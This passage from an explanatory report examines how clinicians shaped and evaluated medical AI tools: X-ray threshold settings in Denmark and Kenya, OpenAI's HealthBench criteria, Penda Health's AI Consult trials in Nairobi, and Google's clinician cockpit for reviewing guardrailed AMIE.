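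Radiologists wanted a different threshold for each disease. A senior radiologist in Denmark would lower it for pneumothorax, to catch every case, and raise it for lung scarring (fibrosis), which is rarely urgent. A senior radiologist in Kenya similarly said that a doctor may treat a suspected infection even if the X-ray looks normal, but a pneumothorax may need a chest tube.

The right threshold also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a trauma hospital and an outpatient clinic use the same model, and each takes 1,000 chest X-rays. At the hospital 100 patients have a pneumothorax, and at the clinic 10 do. With a low threshold, the model catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. With a high threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%. (All the numbers are invented.)

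| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, low threshold | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| Hospital, high threshold | 70 | 30 | 18 | 80% |
| Clinic, low threshold | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |
| Clinic, high threshold | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26% |

At the hospital, the low threshold finds 20 more cases and adds 72 false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra case. At the clinic it finds two more and adds about 79 false alarms, or roughly 40 for each. If $p$ is the share of patients with the disease, the number of extra false alarms per extra case is

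$$\frac{(0.10-0.02)(1-p)}{(0.90-0.70)\,p} = 0.4\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If radiologists at both sites use the same software and would accept 20 false alarms to find one more pneumothorax, the hospital should use the low threshold and the clinic the high one. The low threshold is better only when prevalence is above about 2%.

The example assumes that the model is equally good in both places, which is optimistic. Outpatients may have smaller pockets of air than trauma patients, and the model may miss more of them.

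Prevalence also changes what a confidence score means. Suppose the score of 0.82 is well calibrated at the hospital. If diseased lungs look the same at both sites, and so do healthy lungs, only about 29% of the clinic's patients with that score have a pneumothorax, because the disease is much rarer there. A screen that showed "82%" in both places would mislead the clinic's radiologists.

The radiologists found thresholds hard to set. The final prototype estimated how many false alarms each setting would cause, but a junior Danish radiologist still called the choice "a bit arbitrary", and a senior Kenyan radiologist wanted to try settings in real work and see how many cases the AI missed or over-called. That would take time for a rare disease. At the clinic in the example, the higher threshold misses only two more cases per 1,000 X-rays, so a radiologist would notice the false alarms long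 before the misses and would probably raise the threshold too far.

One Kenyan radiologist considered lowering the threshold on Fridays, so that no emergency would go unread over a weekend with few doctors on call. Another, who had run a department, wanted each radiologist to choose a threshold, because their abilities differ. With personal thresholds, whether the AI flags a patient's nodule could depend on who is working that day. Annalise's software avoids this by letting the hospital set the threshold.

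Adjusting a threshold doesn't help when radiologists mean different things by the same label. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya used "infiltration" and "consolidation" differently, and a Danish junior noted that "vascular changes" could mean an enlarged aorta or congestion in the small vessels. Danish radiologists wrote the project's label hierarchy to match their own terms, so a Kenyan radiologist who lowered the threshold for one finding might get more alarms for another.

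### Heatmaps, boxes and confidence

The prototype could mark a finding with a heatmap, a bounding box or an arrow. Radiologists preferred boxes for compact findings and leaned towards heatmaps for spread-out ones. A senior Danish radiologist liked the heatmap for an extensive pneumothorax but the box for a fracture, because the heatmap was too blurry there. Like the pathologists at PathologyWatch, the radiologists also needed to see the X-ray without any overlay to judge whether the AI was right.

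Zając and colleagues recommend letting users choose the kind of mark. But they also report that users' preferences depend on what the disease looks like, and a fracture looks much the same in Nairobi and Copenhagen. Developers could instead set a default for each finding, so radiologists wouldn't have to choose. Those defaults would still be based on preference, though, and in Melbourne most readers preferred a display that didn't clearly help them.

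Radiologists gained confidence when the AI agreed with them. In the field study, a senior radiologist at a Danish specialist hospital said that if they were 95% sure of a diagnosis and the AI suggested the same one, they would be 100% sure. That is close to right if the AI's mistakes are independent of the radiologist's. With the low threshold above, a positive result from the AI is nine times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, which raises 95% to about 99.4%. But a skin fold that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung could mislead the radiologist and cause the AI to make the same mistake, and then the AI's agreement is much weaker evidence.

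### Seniors, juniors and referring doctors

Senior radiologists said they read a chest X-ray in one or two minutes and had little use for a list of findings they could already see. They disliked having to check "obvious" findings even when the AI was right. Several wanted the AI to show nothing until they had written the report and then point out anything they had missed. This design has a safety advantage they didn't mention, since radiologists can't rely on a result they haven't seen. The prototype didn't work this way because its AI could not compare a written report with the image.

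Juniors may spend tens of minutes on one X-ray, and a senior colleague usually has to approve their report. A Danish junior planned to form an opinion first and then critically examine any disagreement with the AI, and enjoyed being "almost overwhelmed by data". Yet both juniors and their supervisors leaned towards showing juniors only the findings the AI rated with high confidence, because they thought uncertain ones would confuse juniors and make more work for everyone. A high confidence threshold would hide the subtle cases from which a trainee could learn most.

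The evidence on seniority is limited. All four juniors worked at one Danish hospital and all seven Kenyan participants were seniors, so the study can't separate the effect of training from that of the workplace.

Some of the requests could make care less safe. The head of radiology at a large Kenyan hospital, with a backlog of 500 X-rays, suggested giving juniors the ones the AI labelled normal and seniors the rest. Juniors would then have to catch the AI's misses, but the least experienced readers in Dratsch's mammography experiment were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. The plan was meant only as a temporary way to clear the backlog, and a late reading may be worse than a hurried one, but nobody tested the plan.

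The tool was designed for radiologists because only they may report chest X-rays in Denmark. The doctors who order the X-rays have different needs. In 2020, Xie and colleagues studied both groups for *CheXplain*, a prototype that explains an AI's chest X-ray results to physicians. They found that referring doctors wanted justification more than explanation. An explanation shows how the AI reached its result, for example with a heatmap, while a justification gives outside reasons to believe it, such as the patient's test results or an earlier X-ray. This preference makes sense, because a heatmap is of little use to someone who can't judge whether the highlighted shadow is abnormal. It might be no use at all to the nurses and clinical officers who act on the report in the remote Kenyan clinics.

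### No results from patients yet

The University of Copenhagen's *Unumed lends doctors a helping hand* (February 2024) described a prototype and user studies. But Zając's thesis, from the same month, reported that delays in labelling the data had led to talk of limiting the tool to a few findings, and that the team had not yet built in what it learned from the design sessions.

The partners' other published work is mostly about preparing the training data. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023) call their study, *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, a preliminary step towards the tool. Schiavone and colleagues used software to label about 550,000 Danish reports, after experts had labelled 2,475 by hand. The software scored 0.778 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly reported findings. This score measures how well the software reads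 radiologists' reports, which it could do perfectly without being able to find a pneumothorax on an image.

There appears to be no published study of the tool's accuracy on X-rays, and no report that anyone has used it to care for patients. The 5–10% improvement Darkner expected is still a forecast.

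## OpenAI's physician network and a clinic group in Nairobi

A group of clinics in Nairobi built software on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Unlike the X-ray tool for Denmark and Kenya, the software has gone through a randomised trial.

A language model produces text, so its designers have to decide what that text should include, leave out or qualify. OpenAI asked physicians in dozens of countries to decide this by writing scoring criteria. Clinicians in Nairobi instead influenced when the text appears and how easily a busy person can ignore it.

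### Points for what an answer contains

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing language models. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* says the physicians covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a second model, GPT-4.1, decides which of that conversation's criteria the reply meets. There are about 48,000 criteria in total, or roughly ten per conversation.

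Each criterion describes something a reply might contain and carries between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the calculation. If $w_j$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one conversation is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(0, w_j)}$$

A reply's points are divided by the total positive points available, so a perfect reply scores 100% and a bad one can score below zero. The final result is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

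Suppose someone writes that a sharp pain on one side of the chest began an hour ago, that they are short of breath, and that they think they have pulled a muscle. (The conversation and criteria are invented.)

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advice to get emergency care now | +10 |
| A question about recent injury or lung disease | +5 |
| Pneumothorax named as a possible cause | +3 |
| A statement that only an examination can settle the cause | +2 |
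| An unqualified statement that the cause is a pulled muscle | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20. The answer "Get emergency care now, as this could be a collapsed lung" earns 13 of them, or 65%. The answer "This is a pulled muscle, though in rare cases it can be a collapsed lung" earns 3 points and loses 8, for a total of −5, or −25%.

The second reply's score would rise from −25% to 15% if the model either left out the pulled muscle or changed "is" to "may be", because the criterion penalises only an unqualified statement. The two changes leave the patient with different information, but only a physician who thought of that difference in advance could have written a criterion for it.

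Including more is usually the easiest way to gain points. A reply that lists ten causes gets the 3 points for pneumothorax even if it comes ninth, and the other nine cost nothing unless a criterion penalises them. The original HealthBench therefore favours long replies. OpenAI added a correction in a later version, HealthBench Professional. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains, the adjusted score is

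$$s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the original score as a fraction and $\ell$ is the length of the reply in characters. On this formula an extra sentence of 100 characters costs about 0.3 percentage points. In the invented example, a sentence that met even the 2-point criterion would gain 10. The correction discourages padding that meets no criterion, but a model still does well by mentioning anything a physician might have put on the list.

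### How often the physicians agreed

OpenAI also had physicians grade replies themselves, using 34 general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is better than chance, because the physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

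How strict each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, on criteria about whether the model should ask for more context, so this is where developers get the least consistent advice from physicians.

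OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but the choice of grader still matters. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which matched physicians' judgements slightly better than other physicians did (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it gave the same model a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's grader had. A third grader's score was 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's. Small differences between published scores mean little unless the same grader produced them.

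Agreement among physicians doesn't make a criterion right either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a critique by Kenyan researchers, who objected that HealthBench relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases and builds in Western clinical assumptions. They proposed criteria drawn from clinical guidelines but didn't run a test of their own. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that physicians set the points by hand without explaining why one item ranks above another. In the invented example, the deduction for the pulled muscle is 8 points instead of 4 purely as a matter of judgement.

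The first objection looks weaker for the later version, HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, compared the benchmark's 1,135 criteria with published guidelines. It found support for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and, allowing for errors in its own check, estimated the share at 86% or more. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria. But a guideline from a rich country can support a criterion that makes no sense in a clinic that lacks the recommended test.

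### Later versions and current scores

HealthBench has two variants: Consensus, which uses only the 34 general criteria, and Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and tests replies to clinicians instead of the public. According to OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians in 50 countries produced its 525 tasks, and at least three physicians checked each one.

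Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning in OpenAI's own tests. By late 2026 the benchmark barely separated models. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested eight models of very different ability on it and dropped it from the ranking because their scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The paper kept HealthBench Professional, where the ten models that ranked highest overall still had plenty of room to improve.

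| HealthBench Professional score | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| Median of ten models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 |

Seven of the ten models did worst on criteria about gathering and clarifying information. Physicians disagreed most about a similar subject in the original HealthBench, so some of the shortfall may come from criteria that other physicians would have written differently.

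Physicians score lower than the models. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and web access, and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. Becker's notes that OpenAI built the test. The format probably also lowers the physicians' scores, since a colleague's short answer can be exactly what a doctor needs and still miss half the items on a scoring list.

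The larger limitation is that nobody uses the replies HealthBench scores. The score measures whether a reply contains what physicians wanted to see, but not whether a clinician who read it made a better decision or noticed when it was wrong.

### Advisers and staff

The HealthBench physicians form a clinical network that wrote criteria and graded replies, while OpenAI decided how to use the scores. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* presents work with physicians as a way to measure progress and improve replies, and lists qualities it looks for, such as recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* mentions hundreds of medical advisers, 700,000 physician-reviewed replies and 6,924 test conversations before the launch.

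These figures measure how much advice OpenAI collected, not how often it changed a reply. The role of physicians on OpenAI's own staff is even less clear, because the company's public accounts focus on what physicians contributed as a group. An outsider can't tell which decisions an employed physician made, or whether one could stop a release. The Nairobi project is much better documented, and its embedded clinicians worked for the clinics.

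### A check that runs when the clinician leaves a field

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult, software that looks for errors in the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-4o. Penda chose it partly for speed, since slower models with better reasoning would have answered too late to be useful.

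The first version, in February 2024, had a button that clinicians could press for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda replaced it in January 2025 with a version that runs automatically. When a clinician types in one of five parts of the electronic record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

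| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing |

After a red alert, the clinician can still keep the original decision. If they change it, the software checks again. In one example from Korom and colleagues, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

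### What clinicians changed

Members of Penda's clinical quality team served as embedded clinicians, writing the specification and testing the tool with the IT team before release. Frontline staff then gave feedback in surveys and online discussions, and the team watched clinicians at work in every clinic.

The first change was to the timing of the alerts. Penda had planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Moving the check to the end of each field solved this. However, acknowledging a red alert from an earlier field then set off another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert, so the engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

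Penda adjusted the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and the examples of red, yellow and green cases in them. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because no clinician can judge a patient properly without them. Gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. The gaps were real, but fixing them all would have required Penda's staff to drastically change how they take notes, so the team made that threshold more lenient. It also changed the instructions so that the model's feedback would no longer call for details that Penda doesn't routinely collect or tests that its clinics don't have.

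Early versions had only the red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell for problems that didn't justify an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. Watching the clinics also revealed slow responses that had not shown up in testing. After the engineers rewrote part of the software, the model answered in under three seconds on average.

### Fewer errors in the records

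From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. During the other clinicians' visits, the software ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts it would have displayed. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Fifty-seven clinicians had the tool and 49 did not.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They gave each record four scores from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the paper's figures, about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about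 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.23). More than 60% of patients gave no answer. Patient reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%).

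The records are also an imperfect guide. A clinician who listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down appears to have made an error, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the 31.8% drop in history-taking errors may therefore come from better note-taking. The treatment result is more convincing because a wrong prescription is easier to see in a record.

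The physicians also disagreed about what counted as an error. When two rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was 0.223, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%, perhaps because clinicians had already revised their notes to satisfy a similar model.

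The raters found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last check of the treatment was red, 54.0% where it was yellow and 33.6% where it was green. The colours track quality, but the raters still found treatment errors in a third of visits with a green tick. Clinicians who take the tick as approval could stop looking for errors, much as a radiologist might move on from an X-ray without a box. Korom and colleagues didn't test whether the tick had that effect.

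OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. Blinding the raters limited the opportunity for bias, but the evidence would be stronger if an independent team had run the study.

### Coaching and everything else that changed

In the first month, clinicians often saw a red alert and carried on. The final check was still red in 35–40% of visits, about the same as when the software ran silently. Penda then started what it calls active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, managers explained the tool, and each clinician received their own rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved improved at first but slipped back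 towards the end.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect once coaching began, but their published margins of error make this less certain. A rough calculation from those margins gives P values of about 0.07 for the increase in the tool's effect on treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. The benefit for tests didn't grow.

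Even if the improvement is real, coaching may not be the cause. During the first month Penda also sped up the software and rewrote the instructions, and clinicians were still getting used to the tool. Coaches then told them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, which allowed the alerts to arrive in time. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to give the same finished software to two groups and coach only one.

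The safety reports suggest that the technical repairs were important. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. One report concerned an infant who died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the software didn't yet display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

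### The randomised trial

In the trial that followed, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The results were published on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

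Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for the clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (P = 0.13). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another had 24 and 329.

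The trial didn't show that AI Consult helps patients, though it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Its sample size was chosen to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from an alert. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

Clinicians did seem to make better decisions with AI Consult. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to call the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool (the odds were about 1.7 times as high for each). The reviewers relied on written records, a weakness shared with the first study. The proportion of feverish patients who received antibiotics didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

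The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged it somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The physicians couldn't count the errors that the tool missed by reviewing red alerts, because the tool would have shown a green tick in those cases.

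The trial's design may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The trial team added no incentives to use the tool, so the test was closer to ordinary use than to Penda's coached rollout. The trial also started four days after that rollout ended. If the new random assignment ignored the old groups, many control clinicians had just spent weeks learning from the alerts. Korom and colleagues had found signs of such learning in the group with the tool, where the share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35%.

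The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri, prompted by AI Consult, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the tool, Njeri said, "that child would have just gone home." The trial might not have counted sending him home as a failure, because a baby with an undetected heart defect can seem well for 14 days.

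## Google's review screen for doctors who oversee an AI

AI Consult checks what a clinician has already written, whereas Google has tried an AI that interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis for a doctor to check. It is a version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an experimental language-model system that holds text conversations with patients. Google researchers published this version, called guardrailed AMIE, in July 2025. It may not give patients medical advice on its own. A doctor must first approve or change the advice on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which ten physicians helped to design. In simulated consultations, the doctors who used the screen accepted most of the AI's messages, but their edits made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

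### An interview without advice

The rule against advice covers any diagnosis of the individual patient and any recommendation about their treatment, medicines, habits, tests or referrals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes three programs that share the work, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One chats with the patient, asking general questions until it can list some possible diagnoses, then questions that help to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation and invites corrections.

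Another program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, trying up to three times. When the chat ends, the last program writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reviews both later, so nobody has to watch the chat live, but the doctor is still responsible for the decision.

It isn't always clear what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, and all three agreed on only 80% of them. The checking program matched the labels about 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed most with each other, which probably inflates that figure. In one consultation the AI told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation, though a harmless one.

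### Ten physicians and a blank page

To design the screen, the researchers held a one-hour video call with each of ten outpatient physicians, who had between 6 and more than 30 years of experience. After an interview, each physician had 20 minutes to silently sketch an ideal screen for supervising the AI. The instructions compared the AI to a resident (a doctor in training) who checks in by text before finishing a visit.

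All ten wanted a SOAP note, the standard format they had learned in training. Its four parts are Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and Plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). They also all wanted to read the conversation, to see where the AI's conclusions came from and think of questions it hadn't asked, and they wanted to be able to edit any part of the note.

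A designer then drafted the interface from these themes (Stutz and Harris, 2025, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*). The main complaint is at the top, the full transcript on the left, the four-part note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript and a standard message that requests a follow-up consultation. At the bottom, the doctor chooses between sending the drafted message and requesting the follow-up.

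Google came up with that final choice. The instructions had already told the physicians that they would either let the AI share its plan or step in and talk to the patient themselves, so the physicians' input shaped how the screen presents the evidence. In interviews, seven of the doctors who later used the cockpit said the choice was too narrow. They wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or send someone straight to emergency care.

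The physicians made their sketches without a working AI, as often happens in co-design. Doctors who later saw the AI's notes complained that the Subjective section was often one long paragraph and asked for bullet points.

### Amy Zhang's stomach pain

One simulated patient, Amy Zhang, was a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain after meals. According to the actor's script, the most likely diagnosis was a peptic ulcer, an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut.

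On the left of the screen, the overseeing doctor could read the AI's questions about the patient's meals, medicines and family. She had lost 2 or 3 kg and took ibuprofen for headaches. When the AI summarised the conversation and asked if it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding. She then asked if it could be cancer. The AI replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis and that a doctor would review the conversation.

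In the middle, the Subjective part recorded when the pain came and what made it worse. The AI often left the Objective part empty in this study. A nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character asked for her vital signs and got her temperature, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. The Assessment put a peptic ulcer first, followed by inflammation of the stomach or gullet, stomach cancer and several less likely causes. The Plan included an urgent endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach), a drug to reduce acid and a referral to a specialist. On the right, the draft message explained all this in plain language.

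Before sending the message, the doctor added a warning that the patient should go to the hospital at once if the vomiting returned before her examination, especially with blood, severe pain or fever.

This edit could matter a great deal to a patient who may be bleeding. But the message didn't tell her to avoid ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. It told her to avoid only spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, and the doctor didn't add the drug. The plan from the human interview did tell her to avoid drugs of that type. The doctor could have caught the omission by checking the transcript, but had little reason to go back to it because the list looked complete.

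### Sixty scripted patients

In the main experiment, actors played 60 such patients by text chat. Each actor went through the same script with the AI, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a doctor's supervision. Each human group had 20 members, who followed the same rule against giving advice as the AI and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

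| | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Had its message accepted, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The AI did best on most measures, but the experiment put the humans at a disadvantage because they were new to this way of working and had no training in it. Physicians in particular learn to connect their questions to possible diagnoses, and normally they can tell the patient what they think. Stutz and Harris warn against reading the results as proof that the AI is superior to clinicians. The figures for correct diagnoses also come from a Gemini model grading a Gemini system. However, independent physicians also rated the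 AI's lists of diagnoses higher, so the grader alone doesn't explain the lead.

The doctors took slightly longer to review the AI's notes than the human ones, probably because the AI wrote more. Even so, a review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a physician in an earlier AMIE study. That saving assumes that the review settles the case, and doctors declined to send the AI's message in 4 of the 60 cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average time per patient would be

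$$0.60 + \frac{4}{60} \approx 0.67$$

of a consultation, so the saving would shrink to about a third. Real doctors would also need time to look up the patient's earlier records, which these invented patients didn't have.

### What the doctors changed

Across all three groups, the overseeing doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. In the AI's notes, they saw such a reason most often in the Plan, in half of the cases. They added tests and advice to seek more urgent care, removed invented details and cut the AI's long justifications.

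The invented details are one reason to keep the transcript on the screen. In one note, the AI overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Only someone who checked the conversation would know that this reasoning was wrong. The AI made such factual errors at a rate of 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the physicians. The researchers found that the overseeing doctors consistently corrected these errors.

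The edits did much less for the diagnoses. Independent physicians compared the AI's diagnoses before and after review and found that they improved in only 4 of the 60 cases and got worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and in 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. The difference between 13 and 4 is barely larger than chance would readily produce (P is about 0.05 in a simple sign test), so it is weak evidence that review does harm, but it does suggest that review did little to improve the AI's diagnoses.

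The AI's lists were good to begin with, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. The raters compared each list with an answer key, so a doctor who deleted an unlikely disease to shorten the note could lose points even if the patient was no worse off. A diagnosis score also doesn't count a warning like the one in Amy's message. The raters found that the edits improved the plan's advice on follow-up but made its choice of tests worse.

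The cases the AI got wrong are more worrying. Its leading diagnosis was wrong for 11 of the 60 patients, and for 5 of them the correct diagnosis wasn't on its list. Even if the four messages the doctors declined to send and the four diagnoses they improved were all among those 11, three patients would still have received a message with the wrong leading diagnosis, and the true number is probably higher. This resembles the over-reliance of radiologists who accepted wrong boxes, though a doctor reading a transcript has a harder task, because the transcript lacks answers to questions that nobody asked. A wrong first guess may also do no harm if the plan includes the right test. An endoscopy would probably have found Amy's ulcer even if the AI had put gastritis first.

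Independent physicians thought that in 43.3% of cases the overseeing doctor had not edited the patient's message appropriately. The overseeing doctors had received general instructions but no training, so they might do better with practice.

### One screen and no alternative

The doctors reviewed every note in the same cockpit. The study can therefore compare the people and the AI that wrote the notes, but it can't show whether the cockpit leads to better decisions than another screen or an email containing the same note.

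The overseeing doctors rated their experience as fair or better in 80% of reviews of the AI, 75% of reviews of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 65% of reviews of physicians. Since the screen was the same each time, those differences must come from the notes and conversations, so they don't show how well the screen works. In interviews, the doctors liked the familiar four-part format because it let them grasp a case quickly. They found editing mentally tiring, partly because they were rewriting the same note for the patient, other clinicians and billing.

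A direct test would keep the AI's notes the same and change the screen. Half of the doctors could review the notes without the transcript, for example, or write down their own leading diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The researchers could also plant errors, such as leaving out of the note a drug the patient mentioned in the chat. If doctors with the transcript didn't catch more of these errors, the transcript would only be adding reading time. Like the Melbourne radiologists' preference for the overlay, the physicians' request for a transcript isn't evidence that it helps.

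The effect of note length also needs testing. The researchers found no significant link between length and ratings, but they never gave doctors a long and a short version of the same note. The AI can easily produce extra text, all of which the doctor has to read.

### Real patients, without the cockpit

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's first study with real patients, tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell them about possible diagnoses, as suggestions to discuss with their doctor. As a safeguard, a physician watched every chat live on a video call and could stop it. Guardrailed AMIE was meant to make this kind of supervision unnecessary.

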